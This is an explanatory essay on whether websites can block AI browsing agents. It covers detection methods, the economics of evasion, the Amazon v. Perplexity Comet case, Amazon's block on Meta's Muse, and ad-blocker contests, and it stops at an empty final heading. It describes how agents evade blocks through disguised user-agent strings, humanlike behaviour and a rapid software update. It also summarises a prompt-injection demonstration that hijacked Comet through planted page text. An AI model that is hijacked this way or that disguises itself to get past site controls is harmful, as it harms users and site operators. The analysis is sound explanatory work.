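# Can websites keep out AI agents whose developers evade their blocks?

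## How websites tell software from people, and what containing an agent would mean

*US court blocks Perplexity's AI shopping bot from Amazon* (2026) relays Amazon's account of its attempt to block Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant that can find and buy products. Amazon said that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity, the company that makes Comet, released an update that got the assistant past it. Amazon also said that it had warned Perplexity at least five times, starting in November 2024.

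Comet's assistant is an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing or buying, to complete a task for a user. Perplexity is its developer, and Amazon is the platform, the online service that decides who may use it and how. Evasion means changing software or behaviour so that a block no longer recognises or stops it. Platforms have faced evasion before, by spammers, scrapers and people with ad blockers. Some of those contests have settled down and others continue. The outcome of the contest over agents will depend partly on what a site can observe about its visitors and partly on money.

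### How an agent reaches a site

A website's server receives requests from a client, the software on the visitor's side (usually a browser or an app), and sends pages back. It has no direct view of the visitor. When an agent is visiting, the browser loads a page, and the agent's software passes the page to an AI model as a screenshot, its underlying structure, or both. The model returns an instruction, such as to click a button or enter text, the browser carries it out, and the process repeats. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes this design as typical in its study of seven agents. The agent uses the same links, buttons and forms as a person. It therefore works on a site whether or not the owner wants it there, as Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out.

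Where the browser runs matters a great deal. A cloud agent uses a browser on the developer's servers. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's personal agent Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with a browser that the user can watch. Muse's requests therefore come from Meta's machines, and if the user signs in to a shop through that browser, the session is held there too.

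A local agent works inside a browser on the user's own computer, either as an extension or as part of a browser like Comet. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026) divides Comet into an ordinary browser, an assistant that operates inside it, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. Only the browser contacts Amazon. The assistant reads the page loaded in the browser and sends the user's instructions, with some information about the page, to Perplexity's servers, which work out the next step. The user's password and login cookie stay on the device. The cookie is a string of characters that Amazon issues at sign-in and the browser returns on later visits, so that Amazon recognises the customer. EFF is taking Perplexity's side in court, but Educated Guesswork, which also favours the user's right to choose a browser, describes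 the technology in much the same way and calls an agent that shares all of this "basically the user".

Most of the agent traffic counted so far seems to come from local agents. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) attributes 40.7% of agent traffic in August 2026 to Comet and 22% to Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. ChatGPT Agent, which Wang and colleagues class as a cloud agent, produced 19.8%. HUMAN sells bot detection, and its figures cover only the agents it recognised.

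### The layers of access control

An access control is any technical measure a platform uses to admit, limit or refuse a visitor. Platforms combine several of these controls and supplement them with non-technical rules.

The mildest measure is a request. A file called robots.txt, at the top level of a website, names crawlers (automated clients, such as those search engines use to index the web) and lists the parts of the site each may or may not fetch. A few lines might tell ExampleBot to stay out of everything under /checkout/, and an asterisk addresses every crawler the file does not name. Martijn Koster devised the convention in 1994, and *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, later set it out as a proposed internet standard. *RFC 9309* states that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization", and warns that listing a path in the file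 tells everyone where it is. Nearly four in ten of the world's top sites use the file to turn away AI crawlers, according to *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* by Zyte, which sells scraping tools, and some AI crawlers ignore it. A developer can also dispute whether an agent running an errand for one user counts as a crawler.

A browser's requests normally include a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the client's software, but the client can write anything there. Chrome's own string contains the names Mozilla, AppleWebKit, Safari and Chrome. Educated Guesswork explains that websites search the string for familiar names and withhold features from browsers they don't know, so new browsers imitate old ones. Comet does the same by sending Chrome's string. Perplexity may also have wanted to avoid being blocked. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) recounts that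 it declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

A newer scheme, Web Bot Auth, replaces an agent's unverified statement of who it is with a cryptographic signature on part of each request. A platform can check the signature, which makes it hard to impersonate another agent. But an agent can still leave its requests unsigned and give no name. Wang and colleagues list four of the seven agents they studied, including Comet, as not taking part, and agents that do take part can choose which requests to sign. Both robots.txt and self-identification therefore depend on the visitor's honesty.

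A platform can collect network and browser evidence without the visitor volunteering anything. It can look up whether a request comes from a data centre or a home connection. It can also examine how the client sets up its encrypted connection and arranges its request headers, which differ between programs. A script on the page can read the screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores, which together form a fingerprint that the platform uses to recognise a visitor. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, separated six agent frameworks from people and older crawlers by combining connection traits with browser behaviour. Cloud agents are easier to detect because their machines tend to resemble each other and differ from most other visitors' machines. A local agent uses the browser on the user's own laptop and the user's home connection, so in most respects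 it has the user's fingerprint. This evidence does not depend on honesty in the way a name does, but much of it still comes from the visitor's side, and a developer who controls the client can alter it.

Human behaviour is harder to imitate. People move a mouse along curves, type unevenly and scroll in long irregular stretches, while the agents that Wang and colleagues tested made the pointer jump straight to the spot they were about to click. Machine-like behaviour is hard to interpret, though. HUMAN Security notes that rapid navigation and automated form filling, which used to signal an attack, are now normal for a shopping agent. Detectors that can only label a visitor "human" or "bot" also cope badly with agents, which are neither. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), two such detectors classified more than a third of real agents as people. A developer can also teach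 an agent to move the mouse differently.

When the evidence is unclear, a platform can set a challenge, typically a CAPTCHA, which is supposed to be easy for people and hard for software. A challenge tests an ability, so it doesn't depend on the visitor being honest, but Wang and colleagues note that agents can use their underlying models to solve such puzzles. The challenge then only makes access take more time and computing, for people as well as agents.

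Accounts let a shop identify its customers, even if it can't tell whether a person or an agent is operating an account at a given moment. It can require a login before a purchase, tie the account to a payment card, limit what each account may do and close accounts that break the rules. But a local agent inside a logged-in browser has already passed the login check. Requiring a login only for purchases also leaves most of the site open. Amazon shows most of its pages to anyone, logged in or not, as EFF stresses, and in HUMAN's August figures 80% of agent activity was on product and search pages, against 7.1% in user accounts and 2.1% at checkout.

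Contract terms back up the other measures. Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves, according to the complaint that Educated Guesswork quotes. Such a term again relies on honesty, unless the platform can detect a breach and respond by closing the account or going to court. Going to court remains possible, at least in principle. ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Amazon Injunction* reports that when an appeals court lifted an order against Perplexity in August 2026, a footnote preserved Amazon's ability to police automated shopping through its terms of service.

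Few sites use anything close to the full stack of defenses. DataDome, another seller of bot protection, sent ten automated test visitors to each of 21,491 popular sites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through. Only 2.4% had full protection (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). DataDome benefits from finding weak protection, but even if its figures are considerably exaggerated, most of the web would still be open to fairly simple automation. Amazon, which in September 2026 also blocked shoppers who use Muse, tries unusually hard to keep agents out.

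### Exclusion, identification, payment

Containment here means keeping agents within limits that the platform sets. It comes in three grades, and a platform that fails at one may still manage another.

Exclusion, the strictest form of containment, keeps out all forbidden agents, or enough of them that the platform can ignore the rest. Under identification, agents may enter but must say what they are, so that the platform can slow them down, keep them away from certain pages, or refuse a particular one that misbehaves. Under payment, agents may enter if they pay. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, offers a version for crawlers called pay per crawl, and a shop could instead take a commission on each sale.

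The milder grades of containment depend on the strict one. A platform cannot bill an agent that it cannot detect, as Wang and colleagues point out about pay per crawl. An agent also has little reason to identify itself if anonymous agents get the same access for free, and even less if the platform intends to use the name to block it. Amazon's complaint asks for transparent identification, but according to Ropes & Gray, Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to interact with the store. Perplexity therefore had reason to expect that an honest user-agent string would get Comet blocked. Agents are only likely to keep identifying themselves where the platform can hinder those that hide and offers a worthwhile benefit for being identified.

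A contest reaches an equilibrium when neither side would gain enough from changing its methods to do so. Evasion can continue in an equilibrium, since a shop may knowingly let some agents through because a stricter filter would cost more than they do. If the shop gives up blocking entirely, that is also an equilibrium, but the agents are not contained. When one company put up a barrier in August and the other responded with an update within a day, the contest seems not to have been in equilibrium, since both still expected to gain from their next move.

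### What evasion has to earn

Whether a move pays is largely arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of attempts that succeed, *V* the value of a success to the evader, and *c* the cost of an attempt. An attempt brings in *p* × *V* on average, so the evader continues as long as

*p* × *V* > *c*

and stops when the success rate falls below *c* / *V*. Suppose, with invented figures, that a completed purchase is worth 50 cents to an agent's developer and that an attempt costs one cent in computing. The break-even success rate is then 2%. A platform that stops 95% of attempts has built a good filter by most standards, and it still loses: the remaining 5% bring the developer 2.5 cents for each cent spent.

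The platform can change any of the three quantities. Better detection lowers *p*. Caps on what one account can buy lower *V*. An official entrance for agents also lowers *V*, because sneaking in then gains the developer only what the official entrance withholds. Challenges, account closures and the risk of a lawsuit raise *c*. The largest increases in *c* probably come from a chokepoint, a service that evaders cannot easily replace, such as a payment processor or an account system.

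With agents, *c* falls on two parties, the developer and the customer. The developer pays for an update once and spreads the expense over every user. Wang and colleagues put Comet's paying users at 2.4 million, so an update that took $10,000 of engineers' time (again an invented figure) would cost less than half a cent per user. Blocks that a developer can defeat with one update are therefore a weak way to raise *c*. Closing accounts is a stronger penalty, but the shop has to punish its own customers to make the threat real. The customer loses an order history and perhaps a subscription, while the developer loses one user on one site. A developer might well keep evading at a level of risk that its users would refuse if they understood it.

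### When the detector is wrong

Lowering *p* also has a downside, because detectors sometimes mistake people for agents. A false positive is a human, or a permitted agent, that the platform wrongly treats as a forbidden agent. Suppose a site has 1,000,000 sessions, of which 1% are forbidden agents and the rest are humans. Its detector catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the humans.

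| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| People | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |

The detector wrongly flags only 1% of people, but more than half of the sessions it flags still belong to people, because human sessions outnumber agent sessions 99 to 1. If *b* is the agents' share of sessions, *t* the share of agents caught and *f* the share of humans wrongly flagged, then the fraction of flagged sessions that are agents is *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*), or 49% here. To raise that to 95%, the site would have to cut *f* from 1% to about 0.05%, or one person in 2,000.

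One per cent may be too high a share for agents on an ordinary site. Cloudflare counted AI bots of all kinds at 8.7% of requests for web pages in 2025, a figure that Wang and colleagues cite. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports from HUMAN's data for the same year that agents doing browser-style tasks were about 1.7% of AI-driven traffic. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.15%. This estimate is crude because the two companies watch different sites and count requests instead of sessions. Agent traffic has also grown quickly since then, by 27% in August 2026 alone on HUMAN's network. If the share were 0.15%, the same detector would flag about 1,400 agents and 10,000 people, or seven people for every agent.

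How a platform should act on these numbers depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If flagging means blocking, the shop in the table benefits only when an agent would do it more than about 1.04 times as much harm as losing a customer's visit (9,900 / 9,500). That is unlikely for an agent that was about to buy something, but more likely for one that buys up scarce stock or tests stolen passwords. If flagging means only a CAPTCHA, the 9,900 people are delayed by a few seconds and perhaps annoyed, so the site can use a much more sensitive detector, provided that the CAPTCHA still stops the agents.

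Evaders benefit from these errors without becoming undetectable. Suppose an update makes an agent's typing and mouse movements more like a person's, so the shop must flag 3% of humans instead of 1% to keep catching 95% of agents. It then turns away 29,700 people to stop the same 9,500 agents. A shop would probably loosen the filter long before that point, and *p* would rise again.

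## Amazon against Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Muse

Amazon and Perplexity's dispute began before Comet. In November 2024 Perplexity offered "Buy with Pro", a feature that ordered products from Amazon for its customers. Most of the public account of the following year comes from Amazon, mainly from *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter that Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba sent to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, on 31 October 2025.

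According to Kaba, "Buy with Pro" placed its orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity ran. This broke the terms of Amazon's Prime membership and made returns awkward, because the purchases were in Perplexity's accounts. Kaba writes that Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had settled terms.

Comet, which came later, works inside the customer's own Amazon account. That solves the problem with returns, but it also took away Amazon's easiest remedy, which was to close a short list of Perplexity accounts. Kaba says Amazon first noticed Comet's agent in the store in early August 2025, using Chrome's user-agent string, and asked Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, to have the agent identify itself. Perplexity refused, Amazon put up its barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released the new version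 of Comet that got past it. According to Kaba, Amazon then had to trace and block Comet again, and complained to Srinivas and Shevelenko once more in September.

All of this is Amazon's allegation. Kaba doesn't describe the barrier or the software update, so an outsider can't tell whether Perplexity wrote the update only to defeat the barrier. There is less doubt that the barrier failed. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, states as background that neither Amazon's technical blocks nor its letter kept Comet out.

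The letter gave Perplexity until 5 p.m. on Monday 3 November to comply. Amazon sued the next day. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument in the complaint that using "code rather than a lockpick" makes a trespass no less unlawful.

Perplexity replied publicly that Amazon should welcome Comet because easier shopping means more sales, and that Amazon objected only because an agent is a poor target for advertising. Its spokesperson Jesse Dwyer, in remarks reproduced in techyes' *Amazon perplexity ai shopping agent block*, compared Amazon to a store that lets customers hire a personal shopper only if the shopper works for the store. Perplexity also made the advertising point in court, writing in a passage quoted by RetailWire that "AI agents don't have eyeballs" and "cannot be upsold to buy more products". These replies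 concern whether Amazon had any right to object and do not address what Perplexity's engineers did in August.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that binds one side while the case continues. WSGR Data Advisor notes that she thought it a close question. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports her main finding that an agent that enters user accounts on a website that forbids it may break the law, even if the user has given it permission. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it was due to take effect on 17 March, so it never kept Comet out.

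### Who "accesses" Amazon

Amazon had sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and under a similar Californian law. The 1986 act forbids intentional access to a computer without authorisation. A company that sues under it must show that the intruder obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon could easily show the loss because it could count what it had spent on tracing Comet and building barriers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that Amazon cleared the threshold in the district court; the appeal depended on the meaning of "access".

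At the hearing on 11 June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker said that Congress had not really designed the 1986 law for AI, and asked whether an agent ever has intent. Stockopedia reported both remarks. Amazon's lawyer argued that the user cannot be the only one accessing the store, because the shopping stops if the connection between Perplexity and the user's computer is cut. Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's browser, Safari, which fills in a customer's address and card number at the checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store.

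The panel issued its opinion on 4 August 2026. It first described how information travels, relying largely on the Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief. According to the brief, the user's computer sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the assistant to carry out in the browser. Rijo reports that the judges found this description consistent with both companies' accounts.

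The judges found that Perplexity itself doesn't communicate with Amazon's servers, since only the user's browser does. They then considered whether Perplexity gains access through the assistant. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that accessing a computer means entering it or some part of it, and the judges concluded that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not amount to entering Amazon's servers. The assistant couldn't be the intruder either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which the judges read as meaning a person or a company. They regarded the user as the one who enters, and wrote, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

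The second step is less secure than it looks, because calling the assistant a tool leaves open whose tool it is. The judges had said that it "relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). They settled on the user because of where the requests came from and because of lenity, a rule under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule was relevant because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a ground for lawsuits. The judges worried that if Perplexity was breaking in, its customers might be guilty of helping it.

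Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same appeals court decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a service that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. The court held it liable after it kept causing messages to appear on Facebook despite Facebook's blocks and cease-and-desist letter. Kaba had quoted the decision in his letter as saying that "technological gamesmanship" is no excuse once a site has revoked permission. Comet clearly resembles that service, but Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the judges in Amazon's case said Power Ventures' own systems had acted directly on Facebook, without going through a user's machine. Ropes & Gray add that the earlier court had concentrated on authorisation and largely assumed that access had occurred.

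The judges found a closer match in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 district court case about a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The court in that case found no access. Comet's assistant does far more than that extension, since it clicks and buys, but neither developer's servers communicated with the platform's.

Evasion counted against the defendant in *Power Ventures* but hardly mattered in the Comet ruling. If Perplexity never accessed Amazon's computers, it needed no authorisation, and the update that Amazon says Perplexity rushed out in August 2025 could not turn lawful conduct into hacking. The Californian claim failed for the same reason. Cooley reports that on the remaining questions, such as whether Amazon would suffer harm that money couldn't repair, the judges called Amazon's evidence comparatively weak and abstract and were not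 convinced by its security concerns. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

That last line comes from MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), which also covers the end of the appeal. According to FindLaw, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" in its petition. The court refused on 10 September.

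### What Amazon can still try

The case has gone back to the district court, and the judges predicted only who would probably win under two statutes. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote, and they expressly left open tort claims, which are claims for civil wrongs other than breach of contract. WSGR Data Advisor mentions trespass to chattels, which here would mean interfering with Amazon's servers, and tortious interference, which would mean inducing Amazon's customers to break their contracts with it. It also mentions the anti-circumvention rules of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Those rules look like a better fit for the August update because they concern getting past a technical barrier and don't depend on who entered a computer. However, they apply only to barriers that protect copyrighted works, and a shopping order is not a copyrighted work.

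The footnote about Amazon's terms of service refers to terms "for its users", so its most straightforward use is against shoppers. In comments attached to McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's customers if Perplexity itself isn't liable, and finds the prospect uncomfortable. People would have to check every site's terms before letting their browser do anything unusual there. To enforce its terms, Amazon would have to sue or ban people trying to buy from it.

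Goldman also recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers grab scarce seats. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, and RMG relayed their requests through many network addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. This suggests to him that Amazon may yet win on other grounds, or that a developer who helps its users enough becomes the one who acts. Nobody yet knows how much help that takes. McCarthy is less troubled, but he was not neutral, having called the district court's decision "shockingly poor" before the appeal.

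WSGR Data Advisor advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use, and Cooley says that agents that don't relay everything through the user's computer run a greater risk. Local agents are also harder to detect than cloud agents, so the ruling gives developers a reason to choose the design that is harder to block.

The user's computer may not be a sensible place to draw the line. Eric Rescorla, the browser engineer who writes Educated Guesswork, sides with Perplexity on most points but finds the technical question much less clear-cut. He argues that Perplexity runs its models on its own servers for commercial reasons and could ship a weaker one inside the browser. The agent would then pass Amazon's test of cutting the connection, but Amazon would still object to it. A developer could also use the browser on a customer's machine to relay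 requests for its own purposes. Those requests would still come from the user's computer, but most engineers would say that the developer was visiting the site. Rescorla doesn't accuse Perplexity of this. But a rule based only on where requests originate would treat the two cases alike, and a later court will probably have to ask who decided what the browser did.

### Whether an agent should have to identify itself

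The legal dispute stems from a disagreement about how agents should behave on the web and who should have power there. Amazon's case on these questions is stronger than one would guess from its result in court. The company complains that Comet is insecure, makes shopping on Amazon worse, and hides that it is an agent.

The security complaint rests largely on prompt injection. An AI model does not reliably separate its user's instructions from the text it reads while carrying them out, so an attacker can redirect an agent by planting text on a web page. Rescorla, who takes the problem seriously, mentions a demonstration by the browser company Brave in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page and the attacker gained access to the user's Perplexity account and to email from their Gmail. An attacker could also plant text in a product photo on Amazon. Nobody has a complete defence.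 A hijacked agent might buy things for the attacker or post fake reviews, and Amazon would be unable to tell it from an ordinary customer. That seems a decent reason for Amazon to want to know which sessions an agent is running.

Rescorla answers that the damage would be no worse than what an attacker can do with a serious flaw in any browser. Browser makers fix such flaws in practically every release, he says, and Amazon doesn't sue them. He concedes that the comparison depends on cost. A conventional browser exploit is too valuable to use for stealing an iPad, but prompt injection might be worth using against ordinary shoppers if it became cheap and easy.

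Kaba writes that Comet may miss the best price or delivery option on Amazon, and that it doesn't offer customers the chance to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Rescorla dismisses this. He points out that many of Amazon's search results are paid advertisements, and that customers who send Comet to Amazon have deliberately chosen it over Amazon's own arrangement of the shop. He appeals to a principle published by the web's standards bodies, that users' needs come before those of site owners, and he thinks a browser should act for the person using it. He helped write Mozilla's statement of that view when he worked there. If a shop may dictate the customer's software through its terms, he argues, a site could equally forbid ad blockers and sue Brave for building one in.

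The two sides disagree least about disclosure. Rescorla defends Comet's false name by arguing that browsers have always borrowed one another's names. Vivaldi and Brave, which like Comet are built on the same open-source code as Chrome, send Chrome's user-agent string much of the time.

This argument convincingly explains why a new browser would call itself Chrome, but not why Perplexity released an update the day after Amazon put up a barrier specifically against Comet. It also conflates two things a site might want to know: which browser is visiting, and whether a person or an agent is operating it. When Brave identifies itself as Chrome, a person is still operating it. Comet could keep Chrome's user-agent string so that pages display properly, and disclose in some other way when its assistant has taken over. Amazon's main demand was for that disclosure, and the custom of imitating other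 browsers does not justify withholding it.

However, Amazon weakened its request that Perplexity identify its agent. Kaba also demanded that Perplexity respect whatever Amazon decided about agents, so Amazon would probably have blocked the agent if it had identified itself. A rule that required agents to identify themselves, but stopped shops from refusing them just because they ignore advertisements, would satisfy the more reasonable part of each side's case. Neither a statute against hacking nor Amazon's terms of service contains such a rule.

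### Muse, Yelp and Delta

Amazon blocked another agent within ten days of losing its bid for a rehearing. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported on 20 September that shoppers could no longer use Meta's Muse on Amazon.com. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, much as it had with Comet. It had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) reports that Meta refused.

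Meta, like Perplexity, had not made its agent easy to single out. Muse supplied no user-agent name for Amazon to list in robots.txt, according to Manic's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026). Amazon therefore could not use robots.txt, its mildest tool, and relied on its Conditions of Use. Amazon had been able to use robots.txt in 2025 against two OpenAI clients, ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot, as Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reported. These clients fetch live pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question, and OpenAI's economists linked them to about 50 million shopping queries a day.

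Manic goes too far in adding that the CFAA "was gone" by then. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity because Perplexity's servers reached Amazon's only through the user's own computer. Muse is a cloud agent, so Meta's computers do contact Amazon's directly, as the defendant's did in *Power Ventures*, where that fact was decisive. Meta could still argue that the customer, who gives the orders, is the one accessing Amazon's computers. But Amazon would have a better CFAA case against Muse than it had against Comet.

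Meta replied that turning away a personal agent means turning away the customer behind it (Neely, 2026, *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*). Perplexity made the same argument, and it has some merit, since a blocked agent may well take its customer to another shop. Amazon seems willing to lose those customers. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

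By mid-October other companies were also blocking agents, for various reasons. *What websites blocking AI agents means for your work* (Owen, 2026) summarises a report in The Verge: the reviews site Yelp says it admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme, Delta Air Lines prevents agents from booking tickets, and two large financial companies keep them out of customer accounts. Neely passes on users' reports of new blocks at Cars.com and Amtrak.

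These blocks differ in kind. Yelp is asking for payment, and Neely calls its position "a price list, not a principle". Delta's block reportedly concerns the sale itself. The trouble at Cars.com and Amtrak might not be a matter of policy. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, notes that some sites block agents deliberately while others mistake them for scrapers, and a user whose agent fails on a page usually can't tell whether the block was deliberate. A count of sites that "block AI agents" therefore includes accidental blocks as well as deliberate ones. A company might remove an accidental block as soon as somebody there notices lost sales, while a deliberate one could last until the agent's developer pays, gives up or finds a way round it.

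### Whether the blocks have held

Amazon has not managed to keep Comet out. If Amazon's account is right, the barrier it put up in August 2025 lasted less than a day, and later ones also failed. The injunction never came into force, and since September 2026 Amazon has had no court order to rely on. Comet was still the largest source of agent traffic in HUMAN Security's figures for August 2026, a year after the first barrier. Those figures cover many sites, so they can't show how often Comet gets through on Amazon, but they do show that a year of conflict with the largest online shop had not ended its use on the web.

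There is less evidence on Muse. In late October, Neely still described it as cut off from Amazon, and there is no sign that Meta has released an update to get around the block. Nobody has published a test of whether Muse can complete a purchase there. Southern (2026), in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*, reports that by November Muse had become the biggest source of the agent requests that HUMAN observes. The autumn's blocks therefore did not stop Muse from growing, but it could have grown on other sites while Amazon kept it out completely. Amazon's block has probably held, since users could easily have noticed and reported a failure. There is even less evidence for Yelp and Delta.

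Perplexity and Meta both sent agents into Amazon's store without its consent, refused when Amazon asked them to change course, and said that Amazon was really shutting out its own customers. Amazon says Perplexity then changed its software and went back in, while Meta appears to have complained and stayed out.

Size may explain the difference. A start-up's browser is much less appealing if it can't shop at the largest online store, and the start-up has little other business with retailers to lose. Meta makes its money from advertising, much of it bought by retailers, and would be a far more lucrative target for a lawsuit. But the agents' designs also differ, and that might explain all of it. Comet's requests come from millions of homes, while Muse's come from Meta's own data centres, which Amazon can recognise and block in bulk. Meta would have to disguise the source of its traffic to get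 round such a block, without the legal protection that the Ninth Circuit gave to software on the user's machine. Two companies are too few to separate these explanations. Amazon's plan to block Google could help, because Google makes Chrome. If Google puts its shopping agent in Chrome, Amazon will face an agent that runs on users' machines and comes from a company as large as Meta, and it can't respond by blocking everyone who uses Chrome.

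## Ad blockers against publishers

Ad blockers are programs, usually browser extensions, that remove advertisements from web pages. Since the mid-2000s they have grown from a niche tool into one of the most common browser add-ons, and publishers that depend on advertising have fought them for much of that time. Ad blockers are fairly similar to Comet. An ad blocker runs on the user's machine, does what the user wants, and deprives the site of something it expected to gain from the visit, much as an agent does when it ignores Amazon's sponsored results.

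### How blockers find ads and sites find blockers

Most blockers rely on filter lists, which are files of rules for recognising ads. *The Future of Ad Blocking* (Storey, Reisman and colleagues, 2017) gives examples from EasyList, the best-known list, which volunteers maintain. One rule stops the browser from sending any request whose address contains ".com/doubleclick/", so the ad never arrives. Another hides any part of a page that the publisher's code labels "Ad3Right". The ad may still load, but the user doesn't see it.

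A publisher can defeat either rule by changing the address or the label, and the volunteers then have to write another. Storey and colleagues counted about 8,000 revisions to EasyList in 2015, which added some 21,600 rules and removed about 10,000. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026), which compares AI agents with earlier software that acted for users, cites research in which roughly 90% of EasyList's request-blocking rules went unused in typical browsing. Rules that hid ordinary content by mistake could stay on the list for weeks or months.

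A publisher can try to detect the blocker instead of disguising its ads. A script on the page can check whether a well-known advertising script has loaded, or look for the small delays that a blocker causes. It can also add bait, a dummy element that resembles an ad, and check whether it disappears. Gamba and colleagues put the share of high-traffic sites that use such detection at 6–7%. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) cites a figure of 30% for the 10,000 most popular sites. These figures come from studies with different samples and methods, so the difference between them doesn't show how fast the practice grew.

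An ad blocker can also hide from a site's detection scripts. Storey and colleagues built one that leaves the ad in place, covers it with a blank box, and makes the browser give the page's scripts the same answers as it would without the blocker. They tested it on 50 sites that had detection scripts, and none detected it. But the ad still has to download, so the hidden blocker doesn't save data or stop advertisers from tracking the user, and it loses much of what people install a blocker for. *Ad-blocking Games*, by Vratonjic, Manshaei and colleagues, cites a survey of 1,543 Adblock Plus users in which 61.6% called faster loading and lower data use important and 54.3% said the same of privacy.

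### Four states and six moves

Storey and colleagues built a model to show why they disagreed with most people who wrote about this contest, who expected it to escalate for ever or end in the publishers' favour. In the model, any user and publisher are in one of four states. In state 1, the ads appear. In state 2, the blocker removes them and the publisher doesn't know. In state 3, the publisher has detected the blocker and can respond with anything from a polite request to a locked page. In state 4, the blocker has disabled the detection script as well as the ads. The user is winning in states 2 and 4, and the publisher is winning in states 1 and 3.

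| Move | Who makes it | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | User | Installs or improves a blocker |
| 2 to 1 | Publisher | Disguises the ads |
| 2 to 3 | Publisher | Detects the blocker |
| 3 to 2 | User | Hides the blocker |
| 3 to 4 | User | Disables the detection script |
| 4 to 3 | Publisher | Disguises the detection script |

There is no state 5 because browsers give an extension more privileges than the scripts on a page. The extension can rewrite a publisher's script, but the script can't switch off the extension and can only try to avoid detection. The endless arms race therefore becomes three small ones, and Storey and colleagues thought users could make lasting progress in each.

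Their argument about disguised ads was partly legal. American and European rules require ads to be recognisable as ads, so a blocker could ignore the page's code and look for the cues a person would use, such as the word "Sponsored" or the small AdChoices icon that marks many targeted ads. These labels are harder to change than web addresses, which a publisher can change in minutes, because a new labelling standard needs agreement across an industry. Their prototype found all 50 Facebook ads in one test. In another, it found 208 of 212 ads carrying the AdChoices icon, with three false alarms. However, the method depends on ads being labelled, and 37 of the 173 ads they collected from news sites had no label.

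The extension's privileges determine who wins the other two races. Hiding the blocker worked on all 50 sites, and so did disabling the detection scripts, but disabling them required someone to study each of the 40 different detectors the sites used. Storey and colleagues concluded that hiding was more promising.

Much of this advantage exists only because users want the blocker to work. They install it, grant it those privileges and put up with the pages it breaks. A publisher can't usefully warn readers about software they chose to install, and any penalty for using it falls on the audience that the publisher is trying to sell to advertisers.

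Storey and colleagues acknowledged a weak point in the forecast. It assumed that users control their browsers, but a browser maker that depends on advertising revenue might not let them. They expected at least some makers to keep supporting ad blockers as long as users demanded it.

### A label that people can read and software can't

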